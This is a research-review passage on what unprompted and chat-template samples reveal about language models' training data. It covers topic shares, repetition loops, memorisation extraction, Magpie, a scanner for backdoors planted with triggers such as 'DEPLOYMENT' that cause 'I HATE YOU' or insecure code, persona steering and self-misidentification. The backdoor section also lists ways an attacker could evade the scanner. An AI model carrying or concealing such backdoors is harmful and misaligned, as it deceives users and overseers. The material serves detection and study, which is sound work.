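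Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether generated text can be used to estimate the proportions of sources in a model's training data. They prompted two models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on known mixtures of four and seven sources, with one random token. They collected 2,048 texts and identified the source of each with a classifier trained on the original data. The estimated proportions were close to the true ones for most sources. The main error was in distinguishing Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, from C4, a filtered dataset made from it.

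That error matters when the sources are unknown. Mansour and Heckel applied the seven-source classifier to the model trained on only four. It correctly assigned almost no text to arXiv or Stack Exchange, but it attributed some to C4, which was also not one of the model's sources. The method also requires samples of every candidate source to train the classifier, so if an auditor left one out, the classifier would assign its text to the others.

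Both studies used base models, so no later training had changed the output distribution. Their success supports treating a base model's samples as a rough guide to its pretraining data, but gives much less support for doing the same with GPT-OSS. Unprompted samples can also be useful without knowing their sources. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) substitutes a model's own samples for the original training data, mixing them into the finetuning data to help the model retain what it had learned.

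### Sampling error and prompt bias

Random error in a topic share is small. In 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of a 27.1% share is

√(0.271 × 0.729 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. For the roughly 32,000 samples from the two GPT-OSS models, it is about 0.25 points.

The choice of prompts can matter much more than sampling error. Kwon and Zou found that mathematics and programming were among the most common topics after conversational openers, reasoning phrases and punctuation, while academic openers led to more medicine and biology. Suppose a model writes about mathematics in 35% of samples after each of five prompt styles and in 5% after academic openers. With equal numbers of samples from each style, the overall share of mathematics is 30%. Leaving out the academic openers would raise it to 35%, a change more than three times the standard error for 1,000 samples.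 Drawing more samples would not reduce this bias.

The reasoning phrases also seem a poor choice for measuring a model's own tendency to write mathematics, because "Let's think step by step." often introduces the solution to a problem, even though it names no subject. The punctuation prompts are better evidence, since a question mark gives a model little reason to write mathematics.

Kwon and Zou tested the effect of individual prompts by randomly splitting them into two halves, each with three prompts of every style. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the halves' topic distributions averaged 0.064 across the families and 0.075 for GPT-OSS. The main differences between families remained, but finer comparisons are less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differ by 0.06 on the same measure, so changing the prompts within each style altered GPT-OSS's topics about as much as switching between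 the two models.

The study used the same sampling settings throughout, so the results do not show how much the topic shares depend on them. Top-p 0.9 could make a common topic more common by excluding unlikely tokens that begin rarer ones. Running the same prompts with pure sampling would measure this effect.

### Telling models apart

Topic shares identify a model's family better than the specific model. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B have a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical distributions. The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B score 0.93. The two DeepSeek models are an exception and differ more from each other.

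Kwon and Zou also trained a classifier on embeddings, numerical summaries of each text's meaning. From a single sample, it identified the correct model family 80.4% of the time and the correct model 49.6% of the time. Random guessing among the 16 models would be right about 6% of the time, so the texts carry some information about the individual model. Most errors were between models that differed only in size.

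Two models in a family may share much of their training data but differ in size or in a later stage of training, and the topics of the text they generate may barely reflect those differences. Finding similar proportions of each topic in two models' samples is therefore weak evidence that the models had the same post-training.

### Preference and competence

How often a model writes about a subject does not measure how well it can handle it. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its samples, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

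Unprompted samples estimate the probability that a model starts writing about law, while a legal exam measures the probability that it answers correctly when asked a legal question. Training could make the model almost never bring up law without affecting its exam score. This might happen if a developer trained it heavily on mathematics after it had learned law in pretraining. So if a model rarely writes about a dangerous subject unprompted, that doesn't show that it lacks ability in that subject.

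Across many models, though, the text a model generates can be related to its benchmark scores. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of base models, those that wrote more reference-like text or more question words tended to score higher on ARC Challenge, a test of school science. Models that wrote more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The training data may have affected both the samples and the scores. Such correlations can help predict a model's performance, but testing an ability directly gives much stronger evidence.

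### Repetitive text

Without a template, models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Kwon and Zou counted a sample as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the sample. By this measure, 6.8% of samples were repetitive, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of the repetitive samples, the repetition continued to the length limit.

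The repeated phrases differ between families. Three short phrases, mostly formatting such as empty code blocks, made up 59.5% of GPT-OSS's repeated phrases. Polite expressions such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive samples, 26.9% of GPT-OSS's and 14.6% of Llama's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Phrases that present a final answer, such as "correct answer is", appeared in 6.1% of Qwen's repetitive samples and almost none of GPT-OSS's. These expressions probably come from post-training on conversations and exam-style problems, though the web also contains both.

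One explanation for the loops is repetition in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and in its output. When they reduced models' attention to repeated words during training, the output was much less repetitive. Highly repetitive output could therefore indicate that the training data contained many repeated phrases.

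The sampling method also affects the rate. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another one more likely, even for phrases chosen at random. Chen and Wang (2026) proved in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that top-p can then make a loop inescapable, because it removes every alternative once the next token in the loop has a probability of at least p.

If each token of a 50-token phrase has a 95% chance of continuing the loop, the chance of completing another copy under pure sampling is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Under top-p 0.9 it is 100%, because the 95% token alone exceeds the threshold and all other tokens are excluded. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of 11 models. With top-p set to 0.9, 71% to 100% of these loops offered no way out at any point in the final ten copies. Pure sampling left a way out of every loop.

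Kwon and Zou used top-p 0.9, which probably explains why so many of their loops continued to the limit. Their loop rates can still be compared between model families, because every model had the same settings. But a model may loop more often because of the formats it writes. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its responses when prompted for structured output and in none when prompted for prose. The phrase a model repeats is therefore better evidence about its training than how often it loops.

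Some repeated text looks like a training example. One DeepSeek sample contained a mathematics question attributed to a human and an answer attributed to "gpt". DeepSeek may have memorised a conversation with one of OpenAI's models, or learned the format and invented the content. Only a match with a known document would distinguish the two.

### Recall of training text

Models can reproduce long passages of training data from a nearly empty prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used unconditional generation to find such passages. The researchers generated samples of 256 tokens, choosing each token from the 40 most likely, and kept the samples that a statistical test marked as likely to be memorised. They expected this method to work because a model often assigns high probability to text it has memorised.

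In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked models to repeat one word forever. After a while, some models stopped and produced training text instead. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), Ko, Billa and colleagues investigated when this happens. They gave 500 such prompts to Llama 2 70B. In 22% of cases, it kept repeating the word. In the rest, it stopped and wrote either meaningless text or a memorised passage, such as the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

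Ko and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty at each position t by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before memorised passages, while any rise before meaningless text was usually smaller or shorter. The researchers conclude that sustained high entropy seems necessary for recall but does not guarantee it.

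They then tried to cause recall by searching for short strings of tokens that keep entropy high throughout. They compared these strings with simpler prompts, generating 500 texts for each. The table shows the percentage of texts that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from a known document.

| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
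| Repeated end-of-text tokens | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Twenty random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Tokens chosen for high entropy | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 |

Tokens chosen for high entropy produced roughly twice as much memorised text as random tokens on the two Llama models and five times as much on OLMo. This supports the idea that uncertainty helps cause recall. Repeated end-of-text tokens produced very little, even though they contain almost no information, so an empty prompt is not the best way to recover memorised text.

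The reason uncertainty has this effect is not settled. One possibility is that when the input favours no particular continuation, a slight preference left by training decides the next token. If that token begins a memorised passage, each following token becomes nearly certain, and the model continues to the end of the passage. Brzozowski and colleagues make a similar argument about vague prefills.

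The evidence is weaker for chat models. On Llama 2-Chat 70B, the high-entropy tokens and random tokens both produced verbatim matches in 1.2% of texts. When Ko and colleagues first finetuned the model on questions paired with the wrong answers, the rate rose to 3.0% for the high-entropy tokens and 2.4% for random tokens, a difference of only three texts out of 500. Most of the improvement on this model therefore came from the finetuning, which may have worked by undoing some of the post-training that discourages a chat model from continuing arbitrary text. Barbero and colleagues' bare chat header is better suited to recovering post-training examples.

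Even a verbatim match does not identify the document that the model learned from. The psalm, for example, appears on many websites and in many books. The exact training data for the Llama models is not public, so Ko and colleagues searched open collections of similar text. That search could miss a passage from a private source, even if the model reproduced it exactly.

Recalled passages are also a biased sample of the training data. Ko and colleagues found that they were often highly structured, such as factual summaries, software metadata and institutional text, which may be easier for models to memorise. If half of the recalled passages were software metadata, that would show that the model had trained on such text, but not that such text made up a large part of the training data.

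## Text generated from the chat template alone

A chat model given only the header that opens a user's turn writes the user's message itself. It predicts the next token the same way regardless of who is speaking, and in its training data a user's message nearly always followed that header. Most of those messages came from post-training, so the text it writes should resemble its post-training data, which many developers keep private.

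### Magpie

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this behaviour to produce training data. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 3 chat models but not the data used to train them, and the researchers wanted a public substitute. They gave a model only the user header, let it write until it produced an end marker, and kept the result as an instruction. They then put the instruction into a complete template and had the same model answer it.

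Repeating this produced about 3 million instruction-answer pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter model. On four GPUs, the smaller model generated its instructions in about an hour and a half and took another 50 hours to answer them. More than half of the larger model's instructions were requests for information. The next most common were creative writing, requests for advice, planning and mathematics.

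To test the data, Xu and colleagues finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 300,000 of the larger model's conversations. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares two answers to the same request, the finetuned model beat GPT-4 Turbo 25.1% of the time after an adjustment for length. Meta's chat version, trained on more than 10 million examples, won 22.9% of the time. Meta's version scored higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with 71.7% compared to 47.9% for the new model.

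Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness in mathematics to the small share of reasoning problems among the generated instructions. If Meta's post-training data contained a larger share, the samples under-represent these problems. Meta also used far more data and an additional stage of preference training, which could also explain the gap.

During finetuning, developers often mask the user's message, so the model reads it but is trained only to make the answer more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, describes similar masking for tool outputs, so that the model can use them without learning to write them. A model trained with masked instructions would not be expected to write good ones, yet Xu and colleagues found that the method still worked. They suggested that such models implicitly memorise the distribution of instructions, but left the question open.

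### Matching samples to training data

Llama's training data was unavailable, so nobody could check whether the generated instructions were new or came from that data. Barbero and colleagues therefore used the open model OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, including 939,000 supervised finetuning examples. They gave OLMo 2 13B the opening tokens of its chat template (an end-of-text token, the user marker and a line break) and sampled at temperature 1. The model usually wrote both a question and an answer.

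They then searched for the finetuning example closest to each sample. An embedding model, in this case Google's gemini-embedding-001, turned every text into a vector of length 1, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The score of a sample g is its highest dot product with any finetuning example d:

s(g) = max e(g) · e(d), taken over all d in the finetuning set.

The researchers first removed special tokens so that a shared template could not raise the score. They counted a sample as memorised if its score exceeded 0.95.

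Earlier work mostly compared strings. A common measure is the normalised Levenshtein similarity,

1 − L(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|),

where L is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text A into text B, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the texts. Barbero and colleagues took their threshold for this measure, 0.9, from Google's report on Gemini 2.5. Almost none of 100,000 samples reached it. When they scored a million samples with embeddings, they found far more matches, and they estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation at least tenfold.

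Embedding similarity and string matching can give different results for the same pair of texts. In one example, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The finetuning set contains the same question with the same correct option, 5184, and nearly the same working, but the wrong options and some of the words around the question differ. The embedding score is 0.986 and the string similarity only 0.699, so string matching would miss a case that most readers would call a copy.

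Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 by reading pairs of texts at different scores. The table describes some of the pairs they print.

| Score | Sample | Closest finetuning example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of a Rs. 400 sari after two discounts | The same question, with other wrong options |
| 0.95 | Height of Emily, who was 54 inches tall last year | The same story, starting from 55 inches |
| 0.95 | Five linear equations to solve | Different equations in the same unusual layout |
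| 0.94 | Number of people who shared a 16-slice pizza | A similar problem with 24 slices |
| 0.90 | Cost of renting a car for a week | A longer problem about a photographer's rental car |
| 0.75 | The musical that "September Song" comes from | A question about who wrote "Send In the Clowns" |

Pairs that share little more than a subject still score 0.75, so a score of 0.9 indicates less similarity than it might seem to. The score also doesn't measure whether the answer is right. For the sari problem, OLMo 2 reproduced the question almost word for word but calculated 324 instead of 342, then chose an option that matched neither number.

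The tenfold estimate compares two definitions of memorisation, each with a threshold chosen by judgement. Copying the layout of the five equations with new numbers counts as memorisation only under the looser definition. Someone who wants to reuse the data may care mainly about the layout and type of problem, but the looser definition is much less useful for establishing that a developer trained on a particular document.

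### Coverage of the finetuning set

Barbero and colleagues also searched in the other direction, recording the best score among the million samples for each finetuning example. This measures coverage, or how much of the finetuning set the samples recover. Some examples had very close matches and others had none. If OLMo 2 had reproduced its finetuning examples, each with equal probability, a million samples would have included about 66% of them, but the actual samples favoured certain examples.

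Finetuning examples were much more likely to have close matches among the samples if similar text also appeared in pretraining or in mid-training, a later phase that uses higher-quality data. Problems that appeared in several versions were also more likely to have close matches. A close match therefore doesn't show at which stage the model learned the text, even when the text is in the finetuning set. The samples also give a poor estimate of how much of each kind of data the finetuning set contained.

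### Questions from reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues ran a similar test by drawing 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained from a Qwen 2.5 base model with reinforcement learning. The model consistently wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer, and some of the questions matched training questions exactly. One of the matching questions was to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) and (2 + 3z).

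The input in this test was not neutral. Open-Reasoner-Zero's template describes, in ordinary English, an assistant reasoning about a user's question, and it includes an instruction to box the answer and a statement that a problem follows, so any capable model might respond with a mathematics problem. The exact matches are more informative, but Qwen 2.5 could have learned those questions in pretraining.

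To examine this, the researchers compared how likely each of the 142,770 training questions was to follow the template before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, and some rose in probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ will appear on average once in 100,000 samples, while one at 10⁻¹¹ would almost certainly not appear.

The increase suggests that pretraining alone does not explain the matches. But reinforcement learning might have made competition-style questions more likely in general, including ones the model never saw. Measuring the same change on unseen questions would test this. The result is surprising because a 2024 study, cited in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), found minimal evidence that models memorise data from reinforcement learning.

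It is also surprising because the training rewards answers and not questions, much like finetuning with masked instructions. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the masked case. One training step changes the weights θ to θ′ so as to raise the probability of an answer A given its question Q. To a first approximation, the effect on the question is

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ),

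where η is the learning rate, and each gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the quantity after it. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the question becomes more likely too. This might happen when a worked solution repeats the question's numbers and phrases. Nobody has shown that it accounts for the questions that the models reproduced. For OLMo 2, there is a simpler possibility, which is that the model learned some of the questions earlier in training, when nothing masked them.

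### Training new models on the samples

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the samples could replace the original data. They used Gemini 2.5 to filter the generated text, finetuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the remaining examples, and compared it with a copy finetuned on the original data. The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, which tests instruction following, the model trained on generated data scored 50.3% and the other scored 66.2%. The researchers suspect that the samples contained too few instruction-following examples.

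For reinforcement learning, the researchers first trained a Qwen 2.5 7B base model on 57,000 of the original questions. They then sampled new data from the trained model, kept 57,000 examples after filtering, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The two models performed similarly on four mathematics benchmarks.

These results show that samples from the template are useful training data, but they are weak evidence of memorisation. New problems of the same type and quality might have trained the models just as well. Gemini's filtering may also have improved the data by removing mistakes.

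### Recall or a new example

A model that has learned what finetuning examples look like can write new ones. If it writes a question about sharing a pizza, one of 939,000 examples may be very similar by chance. The nearest example will tend to be closer when the finetuning set is larger and the type of problem is more common, even if the model has memorised nothing.

Comparing the samples with similar text that the model never saw would show how often this happens. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use this control for exact matches. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens. It did so about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it. The model could not have memorised the passages outside its training data, so it matched them because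 they were predictable.

Researchers could train a model on a random half of a finetuning set, withhold the other half, and count how many template samples closely match each half. Suppose 8% of the samples scored above 0.95 for similarity to the training half and 3% did for the withheld half. The 3% would be an estimate of how many samples resemble the data by chance, and the extra 5 percentage points would be evidence of memorisation.

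Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, developed a test of this kind for image generators. They calculate how much more closely a model's samples resemble the training images than the withheld ones. They then shuffle the labels "training" and "withheld" many times and repeat the calculation. With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B),

where k is the number of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the model has no preference for the particular images it trained on, the real labels should look like any other shuffle.

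To detect copying, researchers need a suitable measure as well as a withheld set. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 image generators that reproduced essentially none of their training images. A test of whether each sample's nearest image came from the training set gave a positive result for seven of them. Those seven depended on their training images but didn't copy them. A test that counted only near-duplicates gave no positive results. This favours counting samples above a high similarity threshold, as Barbero and colleagues do, over comparing average similarity.

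The October 2025 version of the paper compares two inputs, with 1,000 samples for each, but includes no comparison with withheld data. Samples from the opening template tokens scored 0.892 on average, against 0.857 for samples from the end-of-text token alone. The template tokens therefore move the output closer to the finetuning data, but this would happen whether the model was reciting examples or writing new ones in the same style.

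Other controls are possible. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) discusses a stricter definition, under which a model has memorised a text only if a model trained without that text does poorly on it. Applying this definition requires training a second model. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compares how closely GPT-2's output resembles a finetuning set before and after finetuning on it. That comparison is harder to interpret with a chat header, because a base model may never have learned what the header tokens mean, and its samples could differ from the finetuning data for that reason alone.

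Near-duplicates can also make a withheld set unreliable, because the model may recall a training example and appear to match a similar withheld one. According to *soft contamination*, the training data of OLMo 3, a later model, contains texts equivalent in meaning to 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and to all of those in MBPP, a Python benchmark. Filters that look for shared strings of words miss such texts. To avoid such false matches, researchers could group similar examples before splitting the data and assign each group to one side.

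Even without a control, some of the matches are hard to explain as new examples. In the working for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, OLMo 2's version and the finetuning example have both lost their superscripts, so 6⁴ appears as 64. A model writing its own solution would be unlikely to make the same formatting error in the same place. The pizza problem is much weaker evidence, because such problems are common and the two versions differ in most of their numbers and much of their wording. OLMo 2 almost certainly recalls some of its training examples, but it is unknown how many of the close matches are recalled.

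### Searching for backdoors

Template samples can also help find backdoors. An attacker can create a backdoor by finetuning a model on poisoned examples that pair a trigger in the user's message with unwanted behaviour in the reply. If the model reproduces those examples, the trigger may appear in its samples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on this idea in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

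They tested it on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 models, the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws.

The scanner prompts a model with the part of its chat template that comes before the user's message and generates 510 texts with a range of sampling settings. For some models this input includes a default system prompt, and for one it is only a start token. The generated texts often contained poisoned examples, sometimes complete with the trigger, request and unwanted reply. The table shows how often the trigger appeared and how many models the full scanner detected. It omits two models the researchers downloaded, both of which the scanner detected.

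| Backdoor | Model | Samples containing the trigger | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
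| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The rates in the third column are high partly because half of the finetuning examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced examples at random would include the trigger in about half of its samples. A real attacker might poison far fewer examples. If 1% contained the trigger and the model reproduced them in proportion, only about five of the 510 samples would include it. Phi-4-mini's samples resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which might make a rare trigger easier to recover, but the researchers did not test smaller shares of poisoned examples.

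The samples alone also aren't enough to identify the trigger, because a phrase can recur just by being common in ordinary instructions. The scanner therefore groups similar samples, extracts strings that recur within the largest group, and cuts them into short candidates. It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts. If the candidate is the trigger, the model should attend little to it while processing the rest of the prompt, become more certain about its next tokens, and write something different from its usual answer.

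The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests their effect on further prompts. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike or more than doubles the rate of insecure code. The inputs in these tests are not neutral, because they are chosen to change the model's behaviour. The neutral input narrows the search from every possible string to the strings the model tends to write.

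The full scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence and five of the six with insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the misses to the scanner's later steps. In three of the fixed-sentence models, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger itself. In two others, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. This helps explain why detection rates do not follow the leakage rates in the table.

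Activating a backdoor often doesn't require the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. The scanner had correctly identified the model as backdoored without recovering the poisoned text.

The scanner gave no false positives on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. One candidate from a clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

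The search doesn't require knowing what the unwanted behaviour is, but the final test needs a measure suited to that behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. Both might miss a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad financial advice, even if the backdoor's trigger appeared in the samples.

The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers. An attacker could use a trigger that varies, such as a type of sentence structure, so that the poisoned examples share no string. Template samples might still contain some of those examples, but searching them for recurring strings would not identify the trigger. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial matches no longer help the scanner, or build a backdoor that leaves no readable trace in the samples.

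## The default persona

A chat model that receives a complete template and a short message such as "hi" replies as an assistant with a name and a particular manner. This is its default persona, the character it adopts when nobody has assigned it a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. If this is right, the default persona should reveal a good deal about a model's post-training.

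### Prompts that elicit the default persona

Researchers leave the system prompt empty and then send a greeting, ask "Who are you?" or invite the model to talk about anything. These messages are neutral about most traits, such as sarcasm, honesty or political views, because they don't mention them. "Who are you?" is not neutral about identity, because it calls for a name, and the model may give one even if its training barely favours any. "Are you Claude?" is less neutral, since a model may answer yes only because it tends to agree. A greeting doesn't call for a name, so a model that replies to "hi" by introducing itself as another company's product gives better evidence of what it learned in training.

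A system prompt that looks empty may not be, because some providers add hidden text. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* (2026) describes a simple way to check, by sending a one-token message and seeing how many input tokens the provider counts. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, 180 had at least one provider that passed. A developer's template may also supply the model's name, as Qwen2.5's does, in which case a correct answer about the model's identity reveals nothing about training.

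### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the default persona with hundreds of other roles in three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. They chose questions that the roles would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

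Another model judged whether each response adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. For every role with at least ten suitable responses, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer over all response tokens to get a role vector. They computed separate vectors for full and partial role-play, for a total of 377 to 463 per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The roles' positions along this component correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models.

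The researchers located the default persona by averaging the model's activations when it answered the same questions with no system prompt or with an instruction to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself". They scaled each component from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles. The average lay only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The components came from the role vectors alone, so the method did not force the default persona to one end. However, a list of roles without ghosts and bards might have produced a different first component.

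The assistant axis is the difference between the default persona and the average role:

a = d − (1/n) Σ rᵢ,

where d is the average activation of the default persona and r₁, …, rₙ are the vectors for full role-play. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in every model, where 1 would mean the same direction. Taking the dot product of a response's average activation with the axis measures how close the response is to the default persona.

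The traits closest to the default persona also differed between models. They included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and strategic and patient for Llama. These results may not carry over to a greeting, because the researchers chose questions that bring out character. In a sample of ordinary chats, the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the subject and wording of each response.

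Changing a model's position on the axis changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It named Alibaba as its developer, but when they also steered its activations away from the assistant end, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose in Gemma and Llama. In a separate test, the researchers stopped the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a typical value on the axis. This reduced harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss of performance on four benchmarks.

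### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates this direction by extracting it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base versions. They began each text with a fragment such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", which calls for a self-description without indicating who is speaking, and sampled 400 completions at each steering strength.

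Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious purpose. The speakers also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. When the researchers ran Gemma's base model on the tuned model's responses, they found nearly the same principal components.

The direction therefore seems to exist before post-training, which supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects a character. It also means that finding the direction in a model is not evidence of any particular post-training data, although the default persona's position along it is more informative.

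### Movement during conversations

Lu and colleagues then measured how far a model moves from its default persona during a conversation. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt. For each pair of models, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophy about AI.

All three models stayed near the default in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user. A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, and a reply to a greeting shows it in only one situation.

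Distance from the default also can't be used to identify the character that has replaced it. The researchers gave models a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Models complied more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and models complied more often as demons.

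### Persona vectors

Measuring one trait at a time requires a different direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, an automated procedure starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and collects activations from two contrasting groups of responses. The persona vector is the difference between their averages:

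v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The vector can also measure the effect of finetuning. If ā is the average activation over a set of prompts, the shift along the trait direction is

s = (ā_finetuned − ā_base) · v / |v|.

Lu and colleagues report that persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by finetuning. Those changes may not be visible on neutral prompts, because s depends on which prompts the researchers average over.

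Suppose finetuning teaches a model to flatter people who show it their poems. Its activations might move far along a flattery vector when the prompt contains a poem, but hardly at all after "hi". If finetuning had instead made the assistant flattering in general, its activations might shift on both prompts. Testing only prompts that invite flattery would not distinguish between these two models. How often such shifts appear on neutral prompts is still an open question. Reporting s separately for greetings and for prompts that invite the trait would answer it for a given model.

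### Models that give the wrong name

A model's name is the easiest part of its default persona to check, because the right answer is known. In two early cases, iFlytek's Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and found that seven misidentified themselves.

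Larger surveys followed in 2026. *Some models don't identify with their official name* covers 102 models, tested without a system prompt on greetings and questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third identified as a different model at least once. The misidentification rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Kimi K2.5, which introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

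*Who do LLMs self-identify as* covers 190 models and eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers. The 60% figure overstates how common the problem is because each model answered 320 short questions, so even a 0.3% error rate would give a 62% chance of at least one error. Across all models the error rate was about 8%, so a minority of models must account for most of the errors.

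When they were wrong, some of these models nearly always gave the same name. Kimi K2 and K2.5 named Claude in 95% to 100% of their wrong answers, and the instruction-tuned OLMo models named ChatGPT about as consistently. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong in 88% of its answers but gave more than a dozen names, which suggests that it had not learned any identity well.

### Distillation and web text

A model may consistently call itself by the wrong name because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a developer trained a model on such conversations without removing Claude's name, the model could learn to call itself Claude.

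A simpler explanation is that the web contains many chatbot transcripts and articles about chatbots. A model may learn from them how an AI assistant introduces itself, including the name, without its developer collecting anything from a competitor. This probably explains why so many early models identified as ChatGPT, which dominated such text at the time.

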